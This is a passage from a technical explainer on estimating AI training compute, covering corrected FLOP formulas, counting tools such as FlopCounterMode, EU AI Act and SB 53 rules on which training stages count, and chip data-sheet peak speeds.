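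Neural cellular automata are grids of cells that all update repeatedly using the same small network, so they reuse parameters across both space and time. *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues, 2026) describes one with about 10,000 parameters that solves mazes. On a 13 × 13 grid, it runs for 300 steps and so uses each parameter about 50,700 times. At two FLOP per use, that is 1.0 billion FLOP for one maze, the same order of magnitude as the paper's figure of 1.5 billion. Counting each parameter only once would give 20,000 FLOP.

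### The CNN-LSTM example in Epoch AI's guide

A worked example in Epoch AI's guide combines the two types. A convolutional layer processes each image in a sequence of 20, an LSTM layer reads the results in order, and a small final layer produces the output. The convolutional layer is the one worked through above, but the guide gives its compute as 1.024 × 10¹² FLOP per image instead of 1.6 × 10⁸.

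The guide's table of layers gives the correct formula, 2K²CHWD/S², where K is the filter's size, H and W are the image's height and width, and S is the number of pixels the filter moves at a time. The worked example instead uses 2H²W²CD/S², which squares the image's dimensions rather than the filter's and makes the result 6,400 times too high. Epoch AI's current documentation has the wrong formula in its table of layers.

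For each image, the convolution produces 200 × 200 × 16 = 640,000 numbers and the LSTM turns them into 256, which takes 8 × 640,256 × 256 = 1.31 × 10⁹ FLOP. The final layer is small enough to ignore. Training runs for 10 epochs of 100 batches, with 128 sequences per batch and 20 images per sequence, or 2.56 million images.

| | Epoch AI's example | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, per image | 1.02 × 10¹² FLOP | 1.6 × 10⁸ FLOP |
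| LSTM, per image | 1.31 × 10⁹ FLOP | 1.31 × 10⁹ FLOP |
| Whole training run | 7.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP |

The published total is about 700 times too high. The mistake also changes which layer matters. The guide drops the LSTM from its total as negligible, but the LSTM actually does 89% of the work in the forward pass. (Strictly, the convolution is the network's first layer and needs no gradients for its inputs, which lowers the corrected total by another 4%.)

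A rough check would have caught the error. Each of the 640,000 numbers that the convolution produces is a sum of 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 products, which takes about 250 FLOP. The guide's figure is equivalent to 1.6 million FLOP per number, or two for every number in the input image. Each output of a convolution depends on only a small patch of the image, whereas the guide's figure would be right for a layer in which every output depends on the whole image.

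Another way to check the result is to compare it with a known network. OpenAI counted about 2.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for a full forward pass through ResNet. A single layer with 2,000 parameters should not need 45 times as much, even on a somewhat larger image.

The same check reveals a second error in both of Epoch AI's tables. Transposed convolutions, which some image generators use to enlarge an image, apply each of their K² × C × D parameters once per input position, so the forward pass takes 2 × K² × C × D × H × W FLOP. The tables multiply by C a second time, which makes the result 256 times too high for a layer with 256 input channels.

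### Encoder-decoder models

Some transformers, including many built for translation, have two parts. The encoder reads the input text and the decoder writes the output. Each token goes through only one of them, so the count is

6 × (encoder parameters × input tokens + decoder parameters × output tokens).

If the two parts are equally large, this comes to 3ND, where N covers both parts and D covers both texts. Using 6ND would double the estimate. But many papers count the tokens on one side only. If inputs and outputs are about equally long, D is then half as large and 6ND gives the right answer. (The formula is slightly off in one respect: a few of the decoder's attention matrices process the input tokens.)

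*Hugging Carbon* raises the constant from 6 to 7 for encoder-decoder models. This is reasonable only if D counts just the input tokens or just the output tokens. If D counts both, the constant should be about half as large.

Models such as CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, have one encoder for images and another for text. *Hugging Carbon* counts the image encoder's operations and adds 10% for the text. Using plain 6ND for such a model can distort research that builds on the estimate. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) tested methods for predicting the best model size at a given level of compute. One method, from Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 work, uses 6ND and made reliable predictions for ordinary language models but not for CLIP. *ScAn-Bench* attributes the failure to the compute formula.

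### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. In training, the developers add a random amount of noise to an image, and the network makes one attempt to undo it. Each training image therefore needs one forward and one backward pass:

3 × FLOP per forward pass × images × epochs.

The number of steps used to generate an image does not enter the formula. Jones, Noutahi and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying, Scaling, and Saturating Flow Matching for Cell Microscopy*, trained image generators with flow matching, a closely related method. Their models typically run the network about 300 times per image, so counting those runs would make a training estimate about 300 times too high.

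Many diffusion models work on compressed images. The network that compresses them adds operations, unless the developers compress the dataset once and store the result. Jones and colleagues assumed that the developers of an earlier model, CellFluxV2, had done this, and left the compression out of their estimate.

### Frozen layers

When developers freeze part of a model, each frozen parameter takes four FLOP per token instead of the usual six. If there is nothing to train below it, the backward pass can stop before reaching it, and it takes only two. The total per token is

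6 × trained parameters + 4 × frozen parameters above the first trained layer + 2 × frozen parameters below it.

Counting only the trained parameters can badly underestimate training compute. For example, Jones and colleagues froze nearly all of an image generator with about 700 million parameters and trained a 100-million-parameter adaptor that supplies the generator with information about drug molecules. Gradients must pass back through the whole generator to reach the adaptor. The generator also processes 2,304 patches per image, while the adaptor processes one token, so nearly all the arithmetic takes place in the frozen part.

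*Hugging Carbon* counts a frozen parameter in a language model as 0.2 to 0.5 of a trained one. That range includes the correct ratio for frozen layers at the bottom of a model, a third, but is too low for frozen layers that gradients pass through, where the ratio is two thirds.

### Sparse attention

In sparse attention, each token attends to a selection of other tokens, such as the most recent 4,096. The attention term from the previous section becomes

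12 × L × d × w FLOP per token,

where w is the average number of tokens that each token attends to. Causal attention needs no further halving, because w already leaves out later tokens. For a text of 131,072 tokens, the average under ordinary causal attention is about 65,500, so a window of 4,096 cuts the attention term to about a sixteenth.

The chips avoid this work only if the software skips it. *Asymmetric Attention Heads* (2026) presents a method that gives attention heads, the parallel parts of the attention block, windows of different sizes. In one set of measurements, the method executed about 1.6 times as many operations as FlashAttention, a standard program for ordinary attention. Later versions came close to FlashAttention's count but never went below it.

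Other techniques have the same problem. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of a network during training, usually does this by multiplying numbers by zero, so it saves no operations. In Etcheverry and colleagues' maze solver, a random 20% of the cells skip each update. The program computes every cell's update anyway and discards the skipped cells' updates, so it does 1.25 times the necessary work.

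### How automatic counters work

Anyone who has a model's code can use software to count its operations. Most of these tools automatically apply formulas like the ones above, so they can miss any operation they have no formula for.

PyTorch, the most widely used software for building neural networks, includes a counter called *FlopCounterMode*. It intercepts each operation as the program runs and applies a formula to the dimensions of the matrices. If a backward pass runs inside the counter, it is added to the count. Android's *flop counter*, a copy of an older version of the source code, has formulas for matrix products, convolutions and PyTorch's built-in attention functions, and for the backward passes of convolutions and attention. For convolutions, it counts the gradients for the inputs and for the weights separately, and only if the program computes them, so it handles frozen layers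 correctly.

An operation without a formula counts as zero, unless PyTorch can break it down into operations that have one. This mostly affects custom kernels, which are programs written for a particular chip to speed up a calculation. For example, *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026) describes a custom attention kernel and gives a hand-written formula for its operations. Users can add such formulas to FlopCounterMode. This one counts 2.5 times as many operations in the backward pass as in the forward pass. The mathematics requires only twice as many, but the kernel repeats part of the forward pass to save memory.

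FlopCounterMode also gives the full attention count for a causal model, twice the causal count, because it uses only the tensor dimensions and doesn't account for the later tokens the model ignores.

The other common tools work in similar ways:

| Counter | Source of the count | Backward pass | One multiply-add counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlopCounterMode | Each operation PyTorch runs | Counted | 2 FLOP |
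| fvcore | A recorded forward pass | Not counted | 1 FLOP |
| DeepSpeed profiler | PyTorch functions that the tool replaces with versions that record their inputs | Assumed to be twice the forward pass | 2 FLOP |
| calflops | Much the same as DeepSpeed | Optional, assumed to be twice the forward pass | 2 FLOP |
| XLA cost analysis | The compiled program | Counted if the program includes it | 2 FLOP |

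XLA is a compiler that turns a model's code into instructions for a chip. Its cost analysis covers the small operations that other counters leave out, and it can include work that the compiler adds, such as padding a matrix to a size that suits the chip. It has no formula for custom kernels. It can also count a loop as if it ran only once, and so seriously undercount models whose code runs the layers in a loop. Etcheverry and colleagues avoided this by counting a single step and multiplying by the number of steps.

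Hardware counters on the chip record the operations it performs, so this method needs no formulas. The count includes repeated and discarded work, so it can be higher than the number of operations the model requires. Only someone who can run the model can use these counters.

### Early tests

When Epoch AI was developing its guide, Marius Hobbhahn tested several operation counters on 13 image-recognition networks. The tools that counted only the forward pass, including fvcore, nearly always agreed with one another. Counting the backward pass required an Nvidia profiler, which was unreliable. It recorded some operations as zero and counted others several times, in one case 16 times.

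Hobbhahn found the problem with a test that works for any counter. A batch of 64 images should take exactly 64 times as many operations as one image, and for some networks it didn't. The counts for two other networks, MobileNet and EfficientNet, implied that the chip had run at less than 4% of its peak speed, which also suggested a miscount. After Hobbhahn removed the duplicates, the backward pass took about twice as many operations as the forward pass, as expected in theory.

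Epoch AI concluded that none of the profilers it had tried could measure training compute, and advised caution with all of them. That advice is partly out of date now that FlopCounterMode counts the backward pass. Multiplying the forward-pass count by three is still a good way to check FlopCounterMode's results.

### Errors in recent work

Counting tools still often miss operations in attention. Etcheverry and colleagues counted the operations of another small reasoning model with four tools. For a version without attention, all four results were between 25.6 and 26.2 billion FLOP per step. For a version with attention, FlopCounterMode gave 238.9 billion and XLA gave 245.2 billion on a CPU and 243.5 billion on a GPU, but PyTorch's older profiler gave only 187.5 billion. The profiler had matched the others without attention, so it probably missed some of the attention products.

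In *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models*, Hog, Mallik and colleagues (2026) trained more than 6,000 small models that make predictions from tables, to study how performance improves with compute. They first counted operations with calflops, but found that it had left out the attention products. They then wrote a formula for their architecture and used it to recalculate the compute of the affected runs.

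By their formula, the attention products account for 56% of the operations in each layer of one of their wider models (a width of 64) when the table has 1,200 rows and 17 columns and half the rows are labelled. Leaving these products out would more than halve the count. The error also varies with the size of the table, so it distorts comparisons between runs. The share is smaller in an ordinary language model but can still matter. *ForgeTrain* (2026) puts it at 18.8% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and a context of 4,096 tokens, counting only causal attention.

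Training programs often have built-in formulas for counting operations, which can be out of date for new architectures. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) compared the utilisation that such programs reported with measurements from hardware counters, and traced two large discrepancies to Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training software. In one mixture-of-experts model, the experts worked on vectors smaller than the model's full width of 2,048, but Megatron-LM's formula used the full width, which roughly tripled the operation count.

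The other case was a model with eight billion parameters that mixed several kinds of layer, including recurrent Mamba layers. The version of Megatron-LM in use counted every layer as standard attention plus a dense feed-forward block. It reported a utilisation of 24.5%, while the hardware counters showed 15.6%.

A missing entry in a configuration file can cause a similar error. The tool in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, uses a model's active parameters if the user has entered them and its total parameters otherwise. For gpt-oss-20b, leaving that field blank would make most of the count 5.6 times too high. According to the benchmark's documentation, the XLA profiler adds up the operations of all the chips in a run. Someone who mistook that total for a single chip's figure and multiplied it by the number of chips would count every operation many times.

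Developers still sometimes confuse multiply-adds with FLOP. *RF-DETR* (2025) recounted the operations of several object-detection models with FlopCounterMode. For LW-DETR, the recount was 1.9 times the published figure, probably because its developers had reported multiply-adds. For two other models, it was within about 1% of the published figures. The calflops count was 28% below the FlopCounterMode count for LW-DETR, 11% above it for one of the other two models and almost equal to it for the other.

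Jones and colleagues deliberately count a multiply-add as one operation, which they call the convention in machine learning, and state that their figures are about half the true number of FLOP. For PhenDiff, an earlier image generator, they multiply 50 billion operations per forward pass by 128 images per batch, 50,000 steps and a factor of three. This gives 9.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP if the multiply and the add are counted separately. Anyone who copies the first figure into a database without doubling it will record half the real total.

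The paper's own largest model allows a further check. It has 28 layers, a width of 1,152 and 2,304 patches per image, so its standard layers need about 12 × 28 × 1,152² × 2,304 = 1.03 × 10¹² multiply-adds per forward pass. This matches the paper's figure of roughly 10¹² and confirms that the unit is multiply-adds. Attention products would add another third, so the paper's figure may also leave them out. If it does, a forward pass takes about 2.7 × 10¹² FLOP, nearly three times the paper's figure.

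## Which stages of training belong in the total

Two people can use the right formulas and numbers and still get different totals for the same model because they count different work. Pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, is usually the largest stage. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers may also merge several models into one, abandon runs that go badly, and use other models to generate training data or score answers.

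Work that directly changes the final model's parameters clearly belongs in the total. The disagreements are about work that only prepares for those changes.

### The rules

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines define training compute in two ways, so one model can have two correct totals under the AI Act. For the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, training compute means the operations "directly contributing to parameter updates". For the 10²⁵ threshold, it means cumulative compute, which as a general rule includes everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. Recital 111 of the Act, an explanatory passage, gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples.

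The guidelines are not legally binding, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission's official page for the guidelines lists only the July 2025 text.

Erben and colleagues propose counting a computation if it either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium that works on AI safety standards, gives its own recommendations in a short brief, *Measuring Training Compute*.

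A dash in the table means that the rules do not specifically address the item. A teacher is a model whose outputs another model learns to imitate, and a reward model scores answers during reinforcement learning.

| | European Commission (cumulative compute) | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted | — | Counted |
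| Generating private synthetic data | Counted, including discarded samples | Left out if other models could reuse the data | — | — |
| Generating public synthetic data | Left out | Left out if other models could reuse the data | — | — |
| Training a teacher or reward model | Left out | Left out, unless the two models train each other | — | — |
| Merged models | Training of all the merged weights counted | Shared training counted once, the rest added up | Counted together if developers train the combined model further | — |
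| Discarded runs | Left out if they contributed only lessons for people | Left out | Left out | — |

Under California's SB 53, the total includes compute for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. Epoch AI's database also combines pre-training and fine-tuning in a single total.

### Fine-tuning and inherited compute

Fine-tuning usually adds little. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues assume 9,000 training steps with 16,000 examples each and 1,000 tokens per example. By the 6ND rule, that is

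6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (9,000 × 16,000 × 1,000) = 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP,

or about 1% of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training. The number of examples per step is a guess based on the batch size in pre-training. Fine-tuning batches are usually much smaller, so the true share is probably lower.

Fine-tuning can have a large effect even when it uses little compute. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning that used about 2% as much compute as its original training.

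According to the European Commission, a fine-tuned model's total also includes the compute used to train the weights it started from. If a company uses 10²² FLOP to fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B, the new model's total is still about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the Commission says the company takes on the duties of a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, or about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in this case.

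Developers often release many variants of one model, and each variant's total includes the pre-training compute. When several variants exceed a threshold, the Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers report only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months.

### The arithmetic of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has up to three kinds of cost:

- **Generation.** The model writes its answers one token at a time. The software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, so each token goes through the model only once, in a forward pass. This takes about 2N FLOP per generated token.
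- **Scoring.** Another model may read the finished answers, for example to grade them. If it is the same size as the model in training, each scoring pass takes another 2N per token.
- **Training.** This takes the usual 6N for each token that the developer trains on.

Developers often train a model on only some of the answers it generates. If its answers to a question are all right or all wrong, the model can learn little from them, so developers may drop them.

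Suppose a model has 40 billion parameters and generates 50 billion tokens, half of which the developer trains on. No other model scores the answers, because a program checks them against known solutions. The calculation is then

generation: 2 × (40 × 10⁹) × (50 × 10⁹) = 4 × 10²¹ FLOP

training: 6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (25 × 10⁹) = 6 × 10²¹ FLOP

total: 10²² FLOP.

Applying the 6ND rule to only the 25 billion trained tokens would underestimate the compute by 40%, and applying it to all 50 billion generated tokens would overestimate it by 20%. A reward model of the same size that also processed every answer would add 4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

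Generation takes more compute relative to training when the developer trains on a smaller share of the generated tokens. If the developer trained on only one in ten generated tokens, generation would take 20N FLOP per trained token, more than three times as much as the training itself. These figures exclude the tokens in the questions, as well as the attention term, which can be large when a model writes very long answers.

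In the example, reinforcement learning takes 5N FLOP per generated token, compared with 6N per token in pre-training. N cancels out in the ratio, so an outsider can estimate reinforcement learning's share of the compute from token counts alone. If the developer had pre-trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, reinforcement learning would add only 0.3% to the pre-training compute. To match that compute, the model would have to generate 18 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning.

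### AlphaGo Zero

Generating training data can take far more compute than training on it. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017, learned entirely by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to generate a move and 10¹¹ FLOP to train on it, a ratio of 540 to one.

To choose each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, each of which needed about one forward pass through the network. Training on the resulting position took the equivalent of three forward passes. If each position is used for training about once, self-play should therefore take 1,600 ÷ 3, or about 530, times as much compute as training, and a total that leaves out the self-play games will be more than 500 times too low.

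Erben and colleagues would include the games in the total. The positions were useful for training because they reflected how well the program played at the time, and they would have been much less useful for a different model.

The European Commission's rule for cumulative compute leads to the same result, since the games clearly contributed to the program's capabilities. Its narrower definition for the 10²³ threshold is harder to apply because the Commission does not specify whether generating answers or games "directly" contributes to parameter updates. Leaving this generation out would change the total only slightly for most language models, but it would remove nearly all of the total for a model trained like AlphaGo Zero.

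### How much reinforcement learning developers use

Few developers have disclosed what share of their compute goes to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek gave an unusually detailed breakdown for its reasoning model R1 in a *Nature* paper in September 2025. Training R1 took 41,000 GPU-hours on H800 chips, and creating its fine-tuning data took another 5,000. DeepSeek used 101,000 GPU-hours on R1-Zero, an experimental model that it trained with reinforcement learning alone and then used to help produce R1's first training examples.

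According to DeepSeek's earlier technical report, pre-training the underlying model, V3, took about 2.78 million hours, including the extension to longer texts. The later stages therefore made up 5% of the total hours with R1-Zero included and 1.6% without it. Under the Commission's rules, a developer could leave out the training of R1-Zero because it served as a teacher, but would have to count the compute used to generate private data.

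Both shares are well below the roughly 20% that Erben and colleagues give for R1, an outside estimate they took from Erdil (2025). They use it as evidence that compute is shifting away from pre-training. Judging by DeepSeek's own numbers, the shift was smaller for this model than they thought.

Post-training takes a larger share in later models. DeepSeek's December 2025 paper on V3.2 put the post-training budget at more than 10% of the pre-training cost, and xAI said in July 2025 that it ran reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pre-training. Leaving out reinforcement learning would barely change an estimate for models of GPT-3's generation, but it would halve the estimate for a model that uses as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training.

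A training stage's share of cost or chip-hours can differ from its share of FLOP. Reinforcement learning involves generating text, which usually achieves lower utilisation than pre-training, so it tends to take up a larger share of the chip-hours than of the FLOP.

### Preference tuning of Tülu 405B

Some methods train on preferences without generating new answers during training. The Allen Institute for AI used one of them, direct preference optimisation, for Tülu 405B, a model based on Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues describe the process:

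1. Several outside models and the model itself answer a set of prompts.
2. Another capable model, such as GPT-4o, scores the answers.
3. The developers select pairs of answers, one more useful than the other.
4. A frozen copy of the model, called the reference model, calculates how likely it would have been to write each answer.
5. Training adjusts the model to favour the more useful answers, using the reference model's probabilities as a baseline.

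The last two steps take 2ND and 6ND FLOP. With 150 million tokens, the total is

8 × (405 × 10⁹) × (150 × 10⁶) = 4.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Training the base model took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 80,000 times as much. Erben and colleagues count the reference model's compute because its probabilities are useful only for training this model. They leave out the compute for writing and scoring the answers, since other developers could use the same answers for their own models.

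That choice hardly affects the total. Suppose the answers were private, a model of the same size wrote them, and only one token in ten was kept. Generation would take 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Together with the preference tuning, that is about 0.004% of the base model's compute. Erben and colleagues would not require items this small to be tracked in detail, as long as everything untracked adds up to less than 20% of the total.

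### The dispute over synthetic data

The choice of what to count matters far more when models write a large part of the training data. The European Commission counts the forward passes used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including data the developer discards. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. All 100 count, because the developer could not have selected the ten without generating the rest. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data.

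Erben and colleagues recommend leaving the generation of reusable synthetic data out of the total, whether the data is public or private. They compare this data to text written by people, which also improves a model without adding to its training compute. It is also hard to tell from a dataset which parts are synthetic and which model wrote them. They do not want the rules to treat companies that generate their own data differently from companies that buy it. But they acknowledge that recital 111 includes synthetic data generation in the total.

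How much generating the data would add to the total depends on the size of the generating model and the share of its output the developer keeps. If the generator has G parameters and the developer keeps a share f of the tokens, generation takes 2G/f FLOP for each token kept. Training a model with N parameters on that token once takes 6N FLOP.

| Generator | Share of tokens kept | Generation, per token kept | Increase over 6N |
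|---|---|---|---|
| Same size as the trained model | All | 2N | 33% |
| Same size | One in ten | 20N | 333% |
| Ten times larger | All | 20N | 333% |
| Ten times larger | One in ten | 200N | 3,333% |

Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can move a model across the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 12 trillion tokens, the 6ND rule gives 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If two trillion of those tokens were private synthetic data from a model of the same size, and the developer kept one in ten generated tokens, generation would add 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission's total would be 1.12 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the threshold, while the method of Erben and colleagues would give 7.2 × 10²⁴.

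If the developer published the dataset, the Commission's total would also fall back to 7.2 × 10²⁴, although the model would be the same. This is a weakness in the rule if the aim is to predict what a model can do. The rule also seems to require a developer who trains five models on the same private dataset to include all the compute used to generate it in each of the five totals.

The Commission has the stronger legal case because the recital is explicit. The practical objection from Erben and colleagues is more convincing for data that a developer bought than for data it made, because a buyer may not know how many tokens were generated or with which model, while a company that generated its own data can usually record both.

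Their own test is also hard to apply in some cases. They treat the answers that Tülu's starting model wrote as reusable, but not the positions from AlphaGo Zero's games, although the model being trained produced the data in both cases. The main difference is that AlphaGo Zero kept generating new positions as it improved. Pausing training every few weeks to collect a new batch of the model's answers falls somewhere in between.

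### Teacher and reward models

In distillation, a smaller student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger teacher model. The total depends heavily on how much of the teacher's computation it includes, for example when a student with eight billion parameters trains on a trillion tokens and Llama 3.1 405B supplies its probabilities for every token.

| What the total includes | FLOP |
|---|---|
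| The student's training only | 4.8 × 10²² |
| The student's training and the teacher's forward passes | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Both of these and the teacher's own training | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |

The first total is below both EU thresholds, the second is between them and the third is above both. The European Commission excludes the teacher's training but not its forward passes, so the Commission's general rule appears to include those passes in cumulative compute, which gives the second total. Erben and colleagues reach the same result by listing the teacher's outputs among the inputs made for a specific model. That classification is debatable, because a teacher's probabilities for a fixed text could be stored and used to train another student.

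Likewise, Erben and colleagues count a frozen reward model's forward passes but not the compute used to train it. They make an exception for models that train each other, and count the training of both. In a generative adversarial network, for example, one network produces images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other.

This reasoning could conflict with the Commission's rules on value functions, which some reinforcement learning methods use to predict how well an unfinished answer will score. Developers often train the value function alongside the main model. If it were the same size as the 40-billion-parameter model above and trained on the same 25 billion tokens, training it would take another 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The Commission explicitly excludes this compute, but the exception for models that train each other seems to include it.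 Reinforcement learning would total 1.0 × 10²² FLOP without the value function and 1.6 × 10²² FLOP with it.

### Merged models

Developers sometimes average the parameters of several models to combine their strengths. If all the models started from the same base, the base's training counts only once. For a base that took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and two specialised versions that each took another 10²⁴, the merged model's total is 5 × 10²⁴, not the 8 × 10²⁴ that results from counting the base twice. Averaging several saved versions from a single training run adds practically nothing to the total, because each version already includes the training of the ones before it.

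The results differ more when a developer starts a mixture-of-experts model from separately trained models. The European Commission counts the compute used to produce all the weights. Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the compute of the largest original model, because combining models may not produce capabilities that none of them had. For ten models that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, the Commission's method gives 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while Erben and colleagues' method gives 9 × 10²⁴, just below the EU's threshold.

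Erben and colleagues recognise that developers could exploit their rule by splitting a large run into several smaller ones. They had seen no evidence that this would become common, and they suggest that regulators reconsider the rule if it does.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends treating parts as one model if they have been trained together. If developers combine separately trained models and then train the result further, it is one model and all the compute counts. A chatbot and a separate safety filter that have never been trained together are two models, even if they work together in a product. The Forum's brief does not cover models made by averaging the parameters of other models without further training.

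### Discarded runs and repeated work

A developer may train many small models to choose a design before starting the final run. The Frontier Model Forum leaves out discarded versions because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues regard such experiments as contributions to the field, much like earlier research by other people. The European Commission leaves out experiments that improve a model only through what people learned from them, including failed attempts to generate synthetic data. It also leaves out evaluations and safety tests that do not improve the model's capabilities.

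It is less clear how the Commission would treat a developer who trains five full versions of a model and releases the best. The Commission counts discarded samples because the developer needed all of them to make the selection, and that reasoning could also apply to the four discarded versions.

The Forum, like the Commission, also excludes operations that chips repeat to save memory. Repeating them lets developers avoid storing all the intermediate results that the backward pass needs, but it does not make the model more capable.

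Operation counting leaves out repeated work and abandoned runs unless the estimator adds them. Chip-hours include everything that ran during the recorded time, so a hardware-time estimate can match these rules only if the developer logged each stage separately. Even a developer's complete logs omit work done on other companies' chips, such as generating answers that the developer bought from a closed model.

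## Chips, hours and peak speed

The first two factors of a hardware-time estimate, the number of chips and the time they ran, often come as a single figure in chip-hours or chip-days. In Epoch AI's example, a cluster of 128 TPUs trains a model for two days, which makes 256 chip-days. The third factor, peak speed, comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. Using the wrong line of the data sheet can make an estimate wrong by a factor of more than ten.

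### What chip-hours include

Some developers report only the hours of the final run, while others report a total for the whole project, which may include failed runs, evaluations and fine-tuning. If it is unclear which one a developer has reported, the figure is best treated as an upper limit for the final run.

Calendar time is a worse guide, because chips stand idle when something breaks. Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model it released in 2022, on Nvidia A100 chips. According to *OPT-175B*, an online reference page about the model, training lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, or 63 calendar days. Each chip achieved 147 × 10¹² FLOP/s, and the run took 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP in total. With 992 chips, that would have needed only

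4.3 × 10²³ ÷ (992 × 147 × 10¹²) = 2.9 × 10⁶ seconds,

or 34 days. Multiplying the chips' speed by all 63 days would give 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP, almost twice the reported total. Even the number of chips is uncertain. Some accounts put it at 1,024 instead of 992, perhaps because they include spare servers, but this changes the result by only 3%.

Interruptions seem to reduce utilisation much less in newer runs. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that when Meta trained Llama 3, chips failed about every three hours, but this lowered utilisation by only 1%. They expect a cluster of 100,000 chips to have a failure roughly every 30 minutes.

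Whether to subtract lost time depends on how the developer measured utilisation. OPT's 147 × 10¹² FLOP/s is the speed while training was running, so it should be multiplied only by the hours of actual training. Average utilisation over the whole period already reflects the interruptions, so subtracting the lost time as well would make the estimate too low.

### Adding up periods and chip types

Developers sometimes add chips during a run or move to newer ones. The European Commission tells them to calculate compute separately for each period in which the number of chips is constant, then add up the results. If a cluster contains several types of chip, the Commission's method uses their average peak speed, weighted by the number of chips of each type.

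Suppose a developer uses 1,000 A100s for 30 days and then 2,000 H100s for 20 days, with a utilisation of 40% throughout. The peaks are 312 × 10¹² and 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s, so the calculation is

first period: 1,000 × (30 × 86,400) × (312 × 10¹²) × 0.4 = 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

second period: 2,000 × (20 × 86,400) × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 = 1.37 × 10²⁴ FLOP

total: 1.69 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Applying the weighted average to all 70,000 chip-days would give 1.85 × 10²⁴, which is 9% too high. The weights depend only on the number of chips and don't account for the A100s running longer. The average is therefore reliable only for chips that run together for the same length of time.

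### Reading a data sheet

The table shows peak speeds for two chips in units of 10¹² FLOP/s, which data sheets call teraFLOPS. The H100 figures come from Nvidia's product page and are for the SXM version, which is built into servers with four or eight GPUs. The B200 is from the newer Blackwell generation, and its figures come from Nvidia's data sheet (2026).

| Line in the data sheet | H100, as printed | H100, without sparsity | B200, as printed | B200, without sparsity |
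|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 67 | 67 | 75 | 75 |
| TF32 Tensor Core | 989 | 495 | 2,200 | 1,100 |
| FP16 or BF16 Tensor Core | 1,979 | 989 | 4,500 | 2,250 |
| FP8 Tensor Core | 3,958 | 1,979 | 9,000 | 4,500 |
| FP4 Tensor Core | — | — | 18,000 | 9,000 |

For a typical large language model trained in BF16, the correct peak speed is 989 teraFLOP/s for the H100 and 2,250 teraFLOP/s for the B200, but neither number appears on the BF16 line of the chips' datasheets.

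The printed tensor-core figures assume structured sparsity, in which developers set half of the parameters to zero in a regular pattern and the chip skips the multiplications by zero. The figures include the skipped operations, so they are twice what the chip can perform. Epoch AI considers sparsity relevant only for running finished models, not training them. The sparsity assumption usually appears in a footnote. One version of Nvidia's H100 data sheet reads "Specifications 1/2 lower without sparsity", and the University of Tübingen's *H100* page for users of its computing cluster has a similar note.

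Halving the speed listed with sparsity does not always give the speed without it. For the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 newer GPUs, Nvidia lists an FP4 speed of 1,440 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with sparsity and 1,080 × 10¹⁵ without, a ratio of 1.33 rather than 2.

If a developer trained with structured sparsity, Erben and colleagues would count only the operations on non-zero parameters. For the hardware method, they advise using the corresponding peak speed. This should be the figure without sparsity, since the higher figure with sparsity would also count the skipped operations.

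Tensor cores are circuits designed for multiplying matrices. The plain FP32 line on a chip's datasheet gives the peak speed of its ordinary cores, so using it for a BF16 run makes the estimate too low by a factor of 15 for an H100 and 30 for a B200.

TF32 is easy to confuse with FP32. It lets tensor cores multiply FP32 numbers at reduced precision, and Nvidia advertises that programs can use it without code changes. A paper that reports FP32 training on an H100 may therefore describe a run that used TF32, which has a peak of 495 × 10¹² FLOP/s, more than seven times the FP32 peak of 67 × 10¹².

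A speed quoted without its number format is also ambiguous. For the H100, 989 teraFLOP/s could be the TF32 speed with sparsity or the BF16 speed without it, and 1,979 teraFLOP/s could be the BF16 speed with sparsity or the FP8 speed without it.

### Variants, superchips and boards

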